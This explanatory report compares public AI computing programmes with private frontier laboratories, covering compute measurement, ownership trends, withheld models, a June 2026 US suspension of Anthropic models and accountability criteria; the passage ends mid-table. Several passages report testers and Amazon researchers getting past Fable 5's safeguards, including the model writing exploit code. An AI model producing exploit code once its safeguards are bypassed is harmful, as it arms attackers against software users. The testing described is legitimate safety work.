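# Public computing programmes as a counterweight to private frontier AI laboratories

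## What public AI computing is and why governments fund it

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of specialised chips, and compute is the field's term for the processing capacity of those chips. Public compute is AI computing capacity that a public body owns, pays for or allocates for purposes it has set. Examples include a university group's month on a national supercomputer and a start-up's use of a government voucher at a commercial data centre. Some writers define public compute more narrowly. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines it by who funds it, but also cites the think tank Common Wealth, which holds that the public should own the AI itself.

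Governments bought large computers for other purposes long before they bought them for AI. US defence agencies backed early supercomputers such as the CDC 6600 and the ILLIAC IV, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories later used theirs to model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons. European countries have shared machines since 2010, and since 2018 through a common body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. As late as 2019, governments owned the largest known machines suited to AI. Today companies own most of the capacity, and a handful of frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce the most capable models. Several governments have responded with public AI computing programmes. These programmes might keep publicly accountable bodies close to the frontier laboratories in capability, or they might only support academic research, depending first on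 what the chips are for.

### What AI chips do

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), most often from Nvidia, or a custom design such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). It performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, and these make up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. The developer's software feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing, involves billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model using selected examples and rewards for good answers.

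Developing an AI model takes far more computing than the final training run alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data and other research. The same calculation from stock-market filings gives a share of about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, sizing a public machine to fit one training run leaves out most of the cost of developing a model, unless the staff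 can copy methods that others have already paid to discover.

Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also needs chips. The need has grown with "reasoning" systems, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to research and training and the other half to inference. A government that wants to offer a model to its population has to budget for both.

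### Why capability has followed compute

The best measurement of the link comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They worked out training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Then they fitted the equation

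ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score and c the training compute. The term δ captures progress that the whole field shared in a given period, ν captures the developer's own methods, and ε is whatever remains peculiar to the model. Ten times more compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would move to about 69%.

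Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 80–90% at the frontier. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, while shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5. Methods mattered much more at lower scores. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold. A programme with few chips and good researchers can therefore reproduce an older level of capability, but it is unlikely to set a new one.

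Some of that low cost depends on larger models that already exist. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and someone with a large computing fleet had to build the larger model first. Better algorithms may not close the gap either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of pre-training, found that efficiency gains depend on scale. Builders who kept expanding along the compute frontier gained by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller builders gained far less.

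Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and their formula leaves out the compute used to run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more of the recent progress has come from post-training and longer reasoning. Both also require chips, so the link between capability and compute has probably changed in form more than in strength.

### How to read the units

The Nvidia H100, a chip that became widespread in 2023, is the common unit for comparing AI chips. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The figure measures peak capacity, and real workloads achieve less.

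Governments more often announce their machines in exaFLOPS. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and one exaFLOPS is a billion billion of them a second. These figures can mislead because they depend on precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Simulations of physical systems typically need 64 bits. AI training has moved from 32 bits to 16 and is moving to 8, because chips work much faster on shorter numbers. A thousand H100s provide roughly one exaFLOPS at 16 bits and two at 8.

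A machine's quoted speed therefore depends heavily on the numerical precision used. Tom's Hardware's *21 ExaFLOP Isambard-AI Supercomputer Uses 5,448 GH200 Grace Hopper Superchips* gives the British machine's expected speed as over 0.2 exaFLOPS at 64 bits and over 21 at the lower precision that AI uses, a hundredfold difference. The figure of 21 looks high for 5,448 chips of the H100's generation, which should reach about 11 exaFLOPS at 8 bits. It is presumably the speed in a mode where the chip skips zeros in the data. Epoch AI excludes that mode by counting only "dense" operations.

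Comparisons between machines go wrong in the same way. R&D World called it "fundamentally misleading" to compare 42.5 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, a figure for Google's Ironwood chips, with 2 exaFLOPS at 64 bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which similar speeds at 64 bits hide a large difference at 8 bits. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku reach about 0.56 and 0.44 exaFLOPS at 64 bits, but at 8 bits Eagle reaches 29 and Fugaku only 4.3, because Fugaku has no GPUs. An exaFLOPS figure without a stated precision is close to useless, and the type and number of chips are a safer guide.

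### How the largest machines passed into private hands

Pilz and colleagues collected public records of some 500 AI supercomputers that began work between 2019 and early 2025. Their list of the leading known machine at different dates shows how fast the scale changed:

| Date | Leading machine | Owner | H100e (at 16 bits) | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 3,500 | $200 million |
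| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 14,600 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion |

Public bodies owned about 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. The private share rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the remainder had mixed owners. According to Epoch AI, public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, which compounds to more than thirtyfold over six years, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year.

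The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publish details of their machines more readily than companies do, so the true shift may well be larger than measured.

Private AI computing has outgrown public computing mostly for financial reasons. Once AI models had paying customers, each larger machine helped to produce better products, which attracted investment for the next machine. Companies also need many machines because they serve users as well as train models, whereas a government usually builds a few for research. Public budgets had no comparable source of growth, and the most expensive government machines in the data cost about $600 million each.

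Newer estimates, based on chips instead of machines, show ownership becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. These estimates include public bodies in a remainder that is not broken down, so they cannot be used to update the 15% figure.

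All of the five companies except Meta rent out part of their capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known frontier laboratories, own very little of the hardware they use and rely on such rentals. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, while Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used under half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. A public body can therefore work at the frontier without owning a data centre, but it must then bid for time in the same market as the laboratories. Hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 by the time of that estimate in May.

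### Why governments pay

The oldest argument for public AI computing concerns science. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) starts from the economic concept of a public good, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish for others. Scientific knowledge is the standard example. Its producers capture little of its value, so universities depend on outside money, which they now also need for AI compute. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than an academic group can pay. This is a good case for funding researchers' access to compute, but not a particular reason for a government to train a frontier model.

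Another reason to fund public computing is to support outside scrutiny of AI systems. Academics used to do much of the independent testing, and Pilz and colleagues expect governments to find it harder to track what the models can do as the work moves inside companies. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees dedicated capacity to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, and to a Sovereign AI Unit.

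Other advocates care more about market power and national independence. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) report in *The Global Rise of Public AI* that some hope a public option would bring competition to a market dominated by a few firms, and that many governments worry about leaving AI to large foreign companies. However, public spending can deepen dependence on these companies, because the money tends to go to them. Tarkowski and Sieker warn in *Public AI Policy Brief* that the European Union could spend billions and become more dependent in this way. Davies and Vipra see a tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of public-interest uses, and found that most existing programmes in practice serve researchers.

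### Four ways to provide capacity

Existing classifications differ on what counts as public provision. Sitaraman and Parek classify the American pilot programme as outsourcing, because companies donated most of its resources, while Davies and Vipra classify it as direct provision. It is simpler to classify programmes by what the public body does: lend out machines that others already run, buy computing time, own machines, or found a laboratory.

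Some public programmes pool computing capacity from government centres, universities and companies, and grant researchers set amounts of machine time, called allocations. Such a programme can start quickly and cheaply, but its size depends on how much the partners are willing to give. One example is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. GovExec (2026) reported that it is becoming permanent. The NSF, the US science-funding agency behind it, is setting up a centre to coordinate the partners and run the portal researchers use to reach them.

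When a public body buys computing time, a company builds and runs the facility. The buyer may sign an off-take contract, a promise to purchase part of the facility's output, which helps the owner borrow money to build it. The EU plans to buy time this way at its AI gigafactories, very large data centres that industry will lead. These are different from the EU's AI factories, which are smaller services built around public supercomputers. Buying time avoids years of construction, but Sitaraman and Parek argue that a government that outsources learns less about the technology and so becomes a weaker customer.

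A government that owns its AI supercomputers decides who uses them and for what, but it also bears the loss as they become outdated. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a machine that matched the leader when it opened would have about a sixteenth of the leader's power three years later. Britain has chosen public ownership with its AI Research Resource, a group of national machines that includes Isambard-AI. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. California plans something similar with CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups, which it wrote into law before finding the money to build it.

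The most ambitious option is to found a public laboratory that hires its own researchers and builds its own models. No government has yet founded a "CERN for AI", as some proposals call it, after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Such a laboratory would still have to rent or own machines, but it would also employ staff to build the model, whereas a programme that only hands out machine time depends on capable applicants to do so.

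## What a counterweight to a private laboratory would have to do

A government has to decide what its counterweight is for before it decides how many chips to buy, but public debate often skips the first question. In June 2026 a member of the UK House of Lords asked ministers whether "sovereign AI" meant a complete national set of hardware, software and data or something narrower. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that it meant leverage over the parts of the supply chain where Britain is strong. A programme with that aim might sensibly invest in chip start-ups, while one meant to keep hospitals working when a foreign AI supplier withdraws would spend the same money differently.

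### The problem of withheld models

A withheld model is one that its developer uses internally or offers only to selected customers. A laboratory with one can gain a lead that outsiders cannot copy and may be unable to measure. Its researchers can use the model to make discoveries or design the next model, its business partners can get products that competitors lack, and a favoured government can get a military tool.

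The clearest recent example is in cybersecurity. Anthropic limited a model called Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Members of the scheme, Project Glasswing, could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went on general sale. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* put their number at about 50 organisations. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

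Such a model would also help attackers, which is a good reason to restrict it. A public laboratory that built an equivalent would have the same reason. Public ownership would change who decides on access, but it would not make the model available to everyone.

Governments also restrict models that companies want to sell. At the US government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, though it objected to this kind of process as a long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer, which was stricter than the company had expected. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June for a voluntary scheme in which companies show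 the government powerful models up to 30 days before wider release.

In all these cases the developer had announced that the model existed. When a company keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders depend on the company to tell them how capable it is.

### Four possible functions

A public programme could build a comparable model, check the laboratories' claims, keep expertise outside the companies, or run a fallback in case a supplier refuses or withdraws service. The requirements for these differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The figures below are rough estimates inferred from the size of known machines and the kind of work involved.

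| Function | Compute | Staff | Delay it tolerates | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a comparable model | Several hundred thousand H100e, mostly for experiments | Many hundreds, some with experience of frontier training | About a year behind the best private model | The model arrives years behind and public bodies keep buying private ones |
| Check laboratories' claims | Hundreds to a few thousand H100e, plus access to the models | Dozens to a few hundred specialists | Weeks, if results are to precede release | Findings come late, miss the withheld models or change nothing |
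| Keep expertise outside the companies | Thousands of H100e, shared by many groups for years | Academic researchers and support engineers | A year or two behind in capability | Researchers leave, or study systems too small to resemble frontier models |
| Provide a fallback | Thousands to tens of thousands of H100e for running models | Operators and security staff on call | Hours or days to take over, with a model up to a year old | The supplier withdraws and the machine is full, untested or under foreign control |

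The leading known machine in March 2025 had a capacity of 200,000 H100e. If the leaders' capacity has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory one year behind them in December 2026 would need about 400,000 H100e to build a model. Most of that capacity would go to experiments rather than the final training run. A public laboratory could reduce the capacity it needs by copying published methods, but a company that withholds a model has little reason to publish how it made it.

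Some proposals are far cheaper. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars, according to Hansard. This may well be achievable, and the model might be useful. But it would be unlikely to match frontier models, because good methods make up for much less of the missing compute at that level. A minister should know whether the budget will buy only a sovereign model or one that is also comparable to frontier models.

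Checking claims needs much less compute because the laboratory has already trained the model, and the checkers mainly need permission to use it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. In the same debate, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay such launches, which the minister did not promise. Anthropic had said openly that some techniques would get past the safeguards and that no tester had found one that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, so the release does not prove that the testing failed. But the institute could only advise, and a larger computer would not have given it more authority.

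Public compute helps evaluators stay independent of AI developers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offered the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. An evaluator that runs its tests on the developer's machines can lose access to them if relations with the developer deteriorate. Even a few hundred chips of its own would let it repeat a disputed test, if it also had access to the model.

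All the other functions depend on expertise outside the companies, because a government without people who understand large models can neither judge a laboratory's claims nor run a replacement. Researchers can learn a great deal from open-weight models that are a year old. However, on small machines they may learn methods that stop working at larger scales, a risk that the 2025 study of algorithmic progress makes plausible. They also need a steady supply of computing time, because a doctorate takes several years and a six-month allocation cannot keep a research group together for that long.

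A fallback has to start quickly, but its model can be old. A simple formula gives the number of chips:

N = U × r / s

Here U is the number of people using the model at the busiest moment, r is the number of tokens each person needs per second, and s is the number of tokens one chip produces per second. If 20,000 officials each need 50 tokens a second and a chip produces 500, the fallback needs 2,000 chips. These inputs are illustrative, and AI agents that work for hours on each user's behalf could multiply the number of chips needed many times. The chips can run research jobs between emergencies if the operator's contracts allow it to suspend those jobs. A research machine can do this kind of work, since Isambard-AI already runs finished models for a start-up called Doubleword, according to Hazell (2026) in *UK Sovereign AI*.

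### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, with immediate effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. British users therefore lost a frontier model because of a foreign government's decision, but the order did not single them out, and American customers lost it too.

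The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This is the company's own account, and the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter.

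Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Constantin reported that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

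The practical damage to Britain was probably small, because firms had had only three days to build on the model and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI and so has an interest in the question, wrote that British firms had started building on the model and that the shutdown was by itself a sufficient argument for sovereign AI. The precedent is more worrying than the outage, because the same power could remove a model that banks or hospitals had relied on for a year, and a close ally's request for an exemption achieved nothing.

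A public machine would have helped only in limited ways. Isambard-AI could not have run Fable 5, because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. It could have run an older or weaker open-weight model, but British users could still buy such models. A domestic fallback becomes valuable when a supplier or its government withdraws many models at once, or when users cannot send their data abroad, so planners should size it for those cases.

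The fallback also has to be under domestic control, and location alone does not ensure this. Researchers told Parliament in July that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a control plane, the software that manages the servers. If those companies or their governments restricted access, machines in Britain could become unusable.

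The episode also changed how British politicians described their goal. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February a minister, asked about a sovereign frontier laboratory, said the approach was to secure access to the best global models. In July the Commons science committee cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that Britain might not be able to count on its allies, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* shows that the committee's chair also told Parliament that the Secretary of State now wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute. Spending did not yet match this goal. On 1 June a minister had said that the government's Sovereign AI Fund was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or make the UK self-sufficient,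 according to Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), and the new national AI supercomputer that ministers announced that month is not due until 2030.

### A test of public accountability

Public money does not make a programme publicly accountable. A state could fund a secret military laboratory that answers to almost nobody, or pay for a data centre whose private operator makes all the important choices. Four questions show where control lies.

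A public body should set the priorities for what is trained and answer for them to a legislature. Ministers can leave the choice of experiments to a panel of scientists working under published rules. If an industrial partner decides which models are trained on the machine, the public is helping to fund that partner's research programme.

The programme should have written criteria for who gets access and a way to appeal decisions. Researchers should be able to qualify even if their findings might embarrass a supplier or a ministry. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, while OpenAI and the US government agreed on who would get access to GPT-5.6.

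An evaluator that needs a laboratory's consent to publish is in a weak position, particularly when the results are bad. The British minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute publishes its findings. Some details, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret for a time, and the rules should specify who decides what to withhold and for how long.

Someone outside a public laboratory should have the legal power to halt its training runs or releases, and should have to give reasons. In June, the British institute could test Fable 5 but had no power to prevent its launch. The US government could halt the model within hours, and did so without explaining its evidence in any detail. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The company was defending its own product, but the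 standard is sound and applies equally to a public laboratory.

### The case for public AI, and three objections

Advocates of public AI usually begin with market power. Natalie Foster, who leads the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, argues in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the infrastructure and so keep smaller companies out. She wants a public supercomputing network open to entrepreneurs as well as researchers and government agencies. It would be a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones without replacing them, and she compares it to the US Postal Service. Sitaraman and Parek add that a state gains expertise by running the technology itself, and Davies and Vipra add the public-interest uses.

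The comparison with the post office is only partly convincing. The Postal Service carries anyone's letter at a published price, whereas public AI programmes ration time on their machines. Those machines are also too small a part of the market to lower the prices large buyers pay, though they can help a start-up that cannot afford commercial rates. The argument works better for research and testing that no company would fund, where even a modest machine makes more work possible.

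Critics object that the money flows back to the companies whose power the programme is supposed to balance. Tarkowski and Sieker of the European think tank Open Future gave that warning about EU spending in general, and the rules for the AI gigafactories are now a concrete example. The tender lets hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, act as anchor customers, whose early orders make a facility viable. Services these companies run there may fall outside the facility's sovereignty conditions, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bidders that depend on a few large customers must present a plan with deadlines for finding others. Britain may have a similar problem. More than a third of the companies in the Sovereign AI Fund's portfolio are reportedly American-owned, according to a campaigner's freedom-of-information requests cited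 by Information Matters.

This objection is serious for any programme that promises independence or more competition, but it matters less for checking and research. A testing institute that buys Nvidia chips enriches a dominant supplier, but it can still publish its findings. Where independence is the goal, the contracts have to protect it, for example by giving public users priority in an emergency and limiting the sale of a subsidised company.

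Other critics doubt that compute is the main shortage. In the Lords debate, peers also asked how Britain would attract leading researchers, and Lord Tarassenko's proposal relies on existing expertise and on data from the BBC and the Met Office. Open Future questions the EU's assumption that European companies and researchers will need the kind and scale of computing that its very large new facilities are meant to provide. Staff and access to models are probably scarcer than chips for a testing institute, but the objection is weak for a laboratory trying to match the frontier, where compute accounts for most of the differences in capability. A programme can check whether compute is its main shortage by asking applicants what they would do with ten times their present allocation, and it should hire people before buying machines if few of them have an answer.

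In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further and question whether capability should be the main concern. They argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in the models will. They want reformed institutions and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a government gains little by matching the best private model, because it can buy one nearly as good and spend the savings on organisations that know how to use it.

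The events of June can support either side. The US government interrupted or delayed access to leading models twice that month, and the general public had them within three weeks both times. But Mythos 5 remained available only to selected partners even after the controls ended, so the abilities that give the greatest advantage were the least available.

The three authors also tested whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, which bears on how much a laboratory gains from a model it keeps to itself. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. This suggests that a withheld model could not yet do independent research for its owner, although capabilities are improving fast and the authors plan to repeat the tests regularly. They think a government should prioritise evaluation and a working fallback over building its own frontier model. It could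 start on both with a few thousand chips, but private companies would still decide which capabilities to develop next.

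## How to compare public machines with private laboratories

Governments describe the AI machines they announce in exaFLOPS, megawatts, chips or money, often for a date several years away. Private laboratories disclose much less, usually in gigawatts. A fair comparison should use the same unit and the same date for both sides and, on the public side, count only the chips the public body can direct.

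### From an announcement to a comparable number

The first step is to convert the hardware to H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses 8-bit rates for this, or 16-bit rates for chips that have no 8-bit mode. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). On this measure, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations a second, counts as about 0.66. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips counts as about one.

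If an announcement doesn't specify the chips, readers can roughly estimate the machine's computing capacity from its power or budget. The mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 provides about 945 H100e per megawatt. For large customers on long contracts, the top of the price range Epoch AI assumes for that year is $1.50 per H100e-hour, or about $13,000 per H100e for a full year.

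The unit measures arithmetic but not memory or the links between chips, which matter a lot when a machine runs trained models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A planner sizing a fallback service should test the model on the chips that will run it.

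The next step is to separate running chips from promised ones. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) seeks four medium-sized facilities, which must each open with at least 25,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and three large ones, which must each open with at least 40,000. The better-known figures of 75,000 and 100,000 are for a second phase, which depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The same distinction applies to companies. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months.

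The third step is to count only the share that a public body controls. At a large gigafactory, the EU will pay €200 million for computing time in the first phase, and member states must at least match it. The total is at least €400 million, or €80 million a year over five years. At $1.50 an hour, and with a euro treated as a dollar, that would pay for about 6,000 H100e running around the clock, or 15% of the facility's minimum size of 40,000. The true figure could be 50% higher or lower, because bulk buyers get discounts and managed services cost more than bare chips.

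The comparison also depends on how much of that share one project can use at once. If 200 projects divided a machine of 24,000 H100e equally, each would have 120, which is useful for research but far too little to train a frontier model. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking wants gigafactory operators to provide a single undivided block for very heavy jobs, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. An applicant who needs 6,000 H100e for three months without interruption should get a contract that guarantees it.

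The fifth step is to work out when the public facility will open. Gigafactory operators have up to 18 months to open after signing a contract, so a facility contracted in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028. The second phase allows up to 12 more months once its funding arrives.

Finally, compare the result with the private fleet expected on that date:

share = P / (F × gᵗ)

P is the public capacity that one project can use, F is the private fleet today, g is that fleet's annual growth factor, and t is the number of years until the public machine opens. If the private fleet grows fourfold a year, an 18-month wait cuts the public share to an eighth of what it would be today.

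### What the laboratories have

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are the best available figures for F. They cover all the compute each developer uses for research, training and serving customers, whoever owns the hardware.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | The company's disclosed electrical power |
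| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres, mainly in Memphis |

The intervals come from running each calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest of the four that rest on indirect evidence. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI assumes that the company added Nvidia chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does two and a half times as much arithmetic. A separate calculation from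 OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power capacity.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large. But Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held 470,000 H100e, which makes a total above a million believable. For Google DeepMind, the main unknown is its share of its parent's fleet, for which the model uses a range of about a third to two-thirds.

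This uncertainty does not change the comparison with public machines. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking treats as the most powerful of Europe's AI factories, has about 24,000 H100e. Even the lowest bound in the table is 23 times that figure.

OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled each year, from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. At constant prices, that would bring the fleet to about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026. Another fourfold increase would bring it to 7 million. A range of 5 to 7 million is a reasonable working estimate until Epoch AI publishes its own.

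Anthropic has been growing faster. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for roughly 2.3 to 3 million H100e running for the whole quarter. Some outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which looks high given this spending.

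Individual sites have grown almost as quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest known AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100 equivalents that September to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Pilz and colleagues measured a slower doubling time of nine months in data up to early 2025. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has since become the largest site, with more than a million H100 equivalents.

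Even these figures are out of date for a gigafactory that opens in 2028. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would be about 11 million H100e at the efficiency of 2025 chips, and more with newer ones. A large gigafactory's opening minimum of 40,000 H100e would be less than 0.4% of that, and the 6,000 H100e under public control would be about 0.05%. Companies miss such targets, but even if the forecast were halved, the publicly controlled share would be about 0.1%.

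### Training a frontier model on a public machine

The length of a training run follows from one division:

T = C / (N × R × u)

C is the total computation in FLOP, and N is the number of H100e. R is the peak speed of each H100e, about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 16 bits, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieves. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100e takes 25 million seconds, or 289 days.

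No developer has published the size of the newest frontier runs, but OpenAI has released enough information to estimate one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained this model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 253,000 H100e. Training on that many chips for three to four months would use 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits, and up to twice as much at 8 bits.

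The long-run trend suggests a somewhat higher figure. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when Astra came out. The table therefore uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP as the current estimate, beside the round figure of 10²⁷.

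| Machine | H100e | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 14.5 years | 29 years |
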